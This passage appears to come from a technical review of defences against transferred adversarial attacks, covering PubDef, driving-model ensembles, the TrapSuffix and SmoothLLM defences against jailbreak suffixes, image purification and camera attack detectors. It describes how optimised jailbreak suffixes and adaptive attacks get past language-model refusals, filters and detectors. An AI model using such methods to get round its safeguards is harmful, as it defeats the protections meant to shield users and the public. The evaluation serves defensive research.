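Training against every public model would be expensive, so they chose a few that had been trained in different ways: ordinary training, training to withstand image corruption such as blur, and adversarial training with one or two measures of distance. The way a source model was trained mattered more to the defence than its architecture. This gave four source models for CIFAR-10 and three each for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The table shows each defence's accuracy, with the attacks chosen to do the most damage:

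| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not tested | not tested |
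| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was more accurate than the other defences both with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10, diversity training did not improve on adversarial training against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, the diversity-training method TRS did better than adversarial training under attack, but another, DVERGE, which its developers designed for CIFAR-10, hardly learned the task. Sitawarin and colleagues report that PubDef gained 18 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-100, but its gain over TRS was 11.7 points.

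The more accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images, the more common attacks must be for it to be worthwhile. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifier makes fewer errors than the undefended one only when attackers have altered more than about 32% of its inputs. For PubDef, the threshold is about 3%. These thresholds treat all errors as equally bad, but an error that an attacker chooses can be much more harmful than an ordinary one, which would lower both.

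PubDef also works against public models that it was not trained on. The table gives its accuracy against the most damaging of the 264 combinations, so it was at least that accurate against each of the 20 or 21 models left out of training. However, Sitawarin and colleagues first tested their choice of source models against all the public ones, and replaced one source model each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as a result. The left-out models therefore somewhat influenced the defence for those two datasets, though not for CIFAR-10.

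PubDef's main weakness is that it assumes the attacker uses public models as they are, without training a surrogate or learning from repeated queries. This holds for many published attacks on cars, including the stickers that Wang, Xie and colleagues built on public detectors. But Papernot and colleagues trained a useful surrogate on a hosted model's labels, and Jalwana and colleagues trained theirs on pictures from the web. An attacker who knew the PubDef recipe could also train a PubDef model on similar data and use it as the surrogate. The test lets the attacker choose the best existing model, but it does not cover this case.

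### Why combining models helps less than expected

Fernandez and colleagues combined the answers of their three driving VLMs. They report that this lowered the attack success rate by 12.7 percentage points for Dolphins, 8.3 for OmniDrive and 15.2 for LeapVAD, and that 58% to 64% of attacks still succeeded. They do not state how they combined the answers or which success rates they started from. Subtracting the reductions from the success rate of each model's own crosswalk patch leaves 56.5% to 76.1%, which does not match the range they give.

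The protection gained from combining several models depends heavily on the rule for combining their answers. The crosswalk patch built on Dolphins succeeded 76.0% of the time on Dolphins, 58.3% on OmniDrive and 62.1% on LeapVAD. If the three models failed independently, a majority vote would still give the unsafe answer 72.7% of the time, because each model is wrong more than half the time under this attack. A more cautious system could brake whenever any model recommends it. The attack would then have to mislead all three at once, which would happen 27.5% of the time under the same assumption.

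If the models' failures overlapped across frames as much as possible, the cautious rule would leave the attack with a success rate of 58.3%, the rate on the most resistant model. The cautious rule also increases needless braking in normal driving. If each model brakes needlessly in 5% of situations, independently of the others, the combined system does so in about 14%.

Shared errors limit the benefit of adding models to an ensemble, even when each model is usually right. Suppose an attack fools each model 20% of the time. If failures are independent, it fools a majority of three models 10.4% of the time and a majority of 11 models only 1.2%. Now suppose the attack still fools each model 20% of the time, but 15% of the altered images fool every model because they exploit a feature all the models learned, and the remaining failures are independent. The attack then fools a majority of three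 models 15.8% of the time, and adding models cannot bring this below 15%.

An attacker who knows about the ensemble can also optimise against all of its members, or against similar models, to look for those shared failures. Fernandez and colleagues tried this with a universal patch, but it did no better than their transferred patches, so a weak search may still limit what such an attacker achieves.

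### Misleading the search for a suffix

Developers of language models can try to disrupt the optimisation that produces adversarial suffixes. TrapSuffix, a defence by Du and colleagues, assumes a stronger attacker than PubDef does, one who can optimise a suffix directly on the defended model.

One defence uses 100 rare strings as traps and fine-tunes the model with a small adapter, which adds weights equal to about 0.1% of the model or less. The training steers the attacker's search towards suffixes that contain a trap but lead to harmless answers. It also teaches the model to answer such prompts harmlessly instead of refusing, because some attacks stop searching as soon as the refusal disappears. With AutoDAN, one of these attacks, every apparent success on the defended Qwen and Llama models was a false alarm, as were 96% of those on Vicuna. Suffixes that do work often contain a trap string,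 which the service can recognise.

Du and colleagues state that TrapSuffix reduces the average success rate to below 0.01%, but their detailed results give an average of 0.01, which is 1%. They also count a jailbreak as a success only if the prompt contains no trap string. In 1,500 attempts (100 requests, five attacks and three models), the defended models gave 124 harmful answers, 109 of them to prompts with a trap. The models therefore complied in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 53% without a defence. The rate falls to 1% only if the service also blocks prompts that contain traps.

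The table compares TrapSuffix with two defences that leave the model unchanged. The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, and SmoothLLM changes characters in the prompt at random. The rates are averages over the three models:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | TrapSuffix, jailbreaks without a trap | TrapSuffix, all jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
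| GCG | 35.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Probe | 30.3% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN | 46.3% | 46.3% | 37.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| JSAA | 85.3% | 85.3% | 50.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Transfer | 69.3% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% |

The Transfer attack, designed to produce suffixes that also work on other models, still jailbroke the defended models in 30.3% of attempts. All of these suffixes contained a trap, so Du and colleagues report a success rate of zero.

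The TrapSuffix paper tested attackers who know the traps and avoid them, and found no successful jailbreaks. But the test used GCG on Qwen with 25 requests, and in a test of the same size GCG succeeded on only four requests (16%) without any defence. Testing trap avoidance with the Transfer attack would be much more informative, because that attack's success against TrapSuffix currently depends on suffixes that contain traps. If it worked equally well without them, the service would have no trap to recognise.

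Blocking prompts that contain a trap could also affect ordinary users. The threshold is zero, so a single trap string flags a prompt. On Vicuna, roughly 10% or more of the ordinary text samples that Du and colleagues checked would exceed it. The fine-tuning itself modestly lowered scores on most benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.5 points for Qwen, 0.7 for Llama and 4.2 for Vicuna.

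### Whether ordinary fine-tuning would do the same

Du and colleagues also tested suffixes optimised on the original models against the versions with adapters. The success rate fell to zero for all three model families. This suggests that a developer who starts from a public model can avoid attacks built on that model by training a small adapter. It does not show that the traps caused the drop, because the researchers did not compare the results with those from an adapter trained on ordinary data.

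Other parts of the training may have contributed. Du and colleagues took their harmful training questions from JailbreakBench, the same set of 100 requests they used for testing, so the model may have learned to handle those requests. They also removed the four trap-related parts of the objective one or two at a time, and GCG's success rate stayed at zero in every case. Every version kept at least two of those parts, so either the traps or fine-tuning in general could explain the result.

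Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not always remove a model's weaknesses to jailbreaks. *One Leak Away* found that versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned by others kept some of the original's weaknesses. However, not all of those jailbreaks were optimised suffixes, which may depend more on the exact weights. A direct test would train two adapters of the same size on the same questions and refusals, one with traps and one without, and then try the old suffixes on both with requests that neither had seen.

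A defended model could also be a worse surrogate for attacks on other models. The table shows how often suffixes from the Transfer attack worked on four open and three closed targets, depending on whether the surrogate had TrapSuffix:

| Surrogate | Open targets, ordinary surrogate | Open targets, defended surrogate | Closed targets, ordinary surrogate | Closed targets, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
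| Llama-3-8B | 20.75% | 8.00% | 15.00% | 10.67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.00% | 14.50% | 10.33% | 10.33% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.00% | 7.75% | 2.00% | 3.67% |

Du and colleagues emphasise average reductions in attack success of 12.75% on open targets and 4.33% on closed ones. These figures are percentage points and apply only to the Llama surrogate, for which the relative reductions were 61% and 29%. Averaged over all three surrogates, success fell by 5.5 points on open targets and 0.9 points on closed ones.

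Much of the change comes from a single target, Yi-1.5-9B. Defending Llama reduced the success rate of its suffixes on Yi from 47% to 11%, but defending Qwen raised the rate for Qwen's suffixes from 25% to 51%. The closed targets, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind the models on sale in 2026. Even a consistent reduction would not protect other models while the original weights are public, because attackers can use those instead of the defended surrogate.

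### Smoothing prompts and strengthening refusals

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses. This works because an optimised suffix often depends on its exact characters. Suppose a suffix fails if any of 30 particular characters changes, and the defence changes each character with a probability of 10%. The suffix then survives in only $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of the copies, so a majority vote will almost always reject it. An instruction in plain language can still be understood with a few typing errors.

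Du and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation. SmoothLLM stopped most of the GCG and Probe attacks but did little against AutoDAN on Qwen and Vicuna. The perplexity filter stopped no AutoDAN attacks, which suggests that their text looked ordinary. Averaged over all five attacks, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate from 53% to 23%. It added about 39 seconds per prompt in their set-up, while the perplexity filter added about a tenth of a second. Among separate safety classifiers that checked the request before the model answered, WildGuard let fewer than 1% of attacks through, while LlamaGuard let through about 26%, slightly more than SmoothLLM.

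An attacker who knows about smoothing can search for a suffix that works on average over many randomly changed copies of the prompt, much as a patch designer averages over viewing angles. Du and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only against TrapSuffix, so their figures for SmoothLLM do not show how well it would resist such an attacker.

Developers can also train models to refuse more robustly. If suffixes work by pushing a request away from the refusal direction, as Ball and colleagues found, training that makes refusal harder to suppress should help against suffixes from any surrogate. In Meade and colleagues' tests, the models that resisted transferred suffixes had all undergone preference training, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused far more cyber-related jailbreaks than its predecessor. In both comparisons, the models also differed in other ways. Measuring the effect of refusal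 training would require two versions of one model that differ only in that training. Both would be tested with suffixes built on a third model, and with harmless requests to count unnecessary refusals.

### Cleaning the image

One way to defend a model is to try to remove the attacker's changes from an image before the model processes it. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three simple methods on their driving planners: smoothing the image, adding random noise and varying the colours. They computed the attack directly on each planner, which is a harder test than a transferred attack, but they did not adapt the attack to the defences.

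On DiffusionDrive, smoothing lowered the collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, noise lowered it to 34.5% and colour changes to 36.7%. The defences helped the GTRS planners little, and adding noise raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 37.3% to 41.2%. Bouzidi and colleagues do not report how the defences affect driving without an attack. They suggest training planners to favour safe paths by a wider margin, or adding a check based on geometry and the car's motion that rejects unsafe paths. Such a check need not share the planner's weaknesses if it does not rely on the same corrupted view of the scene.

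Purification is a more elaborate form of cleaning. A diffusion purifier, for example, adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean image. Because the purifier runs before the classifier, the developer can add it without retraining the classifier.

Whether purification is secure depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a developer collects ten published attacks that rely on very fine patterns and puts a filter in front of the model that blurs away any detail smaller than four pixels. The attacks' success rate falls from 60% to 2%. An attacker who learns about the filter then puts the same filter in front of the surrogate and repeats the optimisation. This produces coarser patterns that survive the blurring. The new attack might succeed 45% of the time, still without any query to the target, in which case the 2% measured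 on the old attacks greatly overstated the protection.

If $A_0$ is the set of attacks the developer tested and $A$ the set of all attacks an attacker could build, then

$$\max_{a\in A_0}\text{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}\text{ASR}(a)$$

Security depends on the right-hand side, but a test with fixed attacks measures only the left. A high attack success rate therefore shows that a defence has failed, but a low one does not show that it works.

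Wang, Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with real purifiers. A purifier easily removes ordinary PGD perturbations, which are computed on the classifier alone. Their adaptive attack puts a diffusion purifier in front of the surrogate classifier and averages the gradients over the purifier's random noise. They tested the altered images on eight other purifiers, ranging from simple filters and JPEG compression to recent diffusion methods. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with pixel values changed by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

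They argue that this happens because defences trained or designed to preserve the same robust behaviour tend to remain sensitive to the same changes. An attack that gets past one may therefore get past others of its kind. To compare these sensitivities, they developed maps that also work for defences without usable gradients, such as JPEG compression. They report the same pattern among adversarially trained classifiers and among VLMs with robust vision encoders, though the problem is most severe for purifiers.

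If Wang, Zheng and colleagues are right, keeping the exact purifier secret offers little protection when a similar one is public. Switching between purifiers at random also offers little protection, because one altered image may work against all of them. A mixture of defences that fail on different inputs might do better, but the researchers did not test transfer between different types of defence, such as from adversarial training to purification.

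An outsider attacking a private system would probably achieve less than 80.4%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same classifier behind the surrogate and target purifiers to isolate the purifier's effect. They point out that sharing a classifier is not enough to make attacks transfer, since attacks built with weak purifiers did poorly against strong ones. But a real attacker would usually have to guess the classifier as well, which could make the attack less effective.

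### Detecting an attack on a car's cameras

A system can try to detect altered inputs instead of cleaning them. The detector in *AD²* looks for inconsistencies between the overlapping views of a car's left, centre and right cameras, and between one moment and the next. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers. One transformer block then compares the three cameras, a second compares successive moments, and a classifier labels the current images as normal or as one of three types of attack: blurring caused by sound, false objects added to the image, or coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference.

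The detector, trained on one simulated route and tested on another, labelled all 4,450 test examples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. CyberDet, an earlier detector, was 98.1% accurate but mislabelled 2.5% of the normal examples, which would mean a false alarm every two seconds in a car that checks 20 frames per second.

Even a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 normal examples could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.2%, or one alarm every 25 seconds. A system that brakes on a single alarm would need much stronger evidence, from many roads and kinds of weather. It could wait for several alarms in a row, but it might then miss attacks on only some of the frames.

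The test attacks were also the same three types used in training. When the researchers tried to detect attacks as unusual images, without training on examples, the blurred images stood out, but the other two types were hard to separate from normal ones. The detector's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a new kind of attack. It may miss a printed poster or sticker, since a real object looks consistent across cameras and over time.

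The researchers assumed that attackers do not know about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would be difficult, because sound and electromagnetic interference are hard to control precisely. This is reasonable for those two attacks, but the false objects are digital changes that an attacker can optimise. Such an attacker could train a surrogate detector $D_s$ and solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\lambda\,D_s(x+\delta)$$

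where $D_s$ gives a higher score the more an input looks like an attack, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The attack would then have to transfer to both the driving model and the detector, which should be harder than transferring to the driving model alone. How much harder depends on whether the two rely on different features of the image.

A detector can also give an attacker a new way to disrupt the car. The researchers suggest that the car could stop safely when the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who only wants to stop traffic could then set off the alarm with an obvious attack, without having to fool the driving model.

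Testers can evaluate a transfer defence adaptively without giving the attacker access to the target. They can keep the target's weights and outputs secret but let the attacker know the method, build a copy of the defence with different data and a different random seed, and optimise against that copy. For PubDef, the surrogate would be a separately trained PubDef model. For the driving detector, the attacker would target a surrogate planner and a surrogate detector together. The test would still measure a transfer rate, but for an attacker who has read the published description of the defence.
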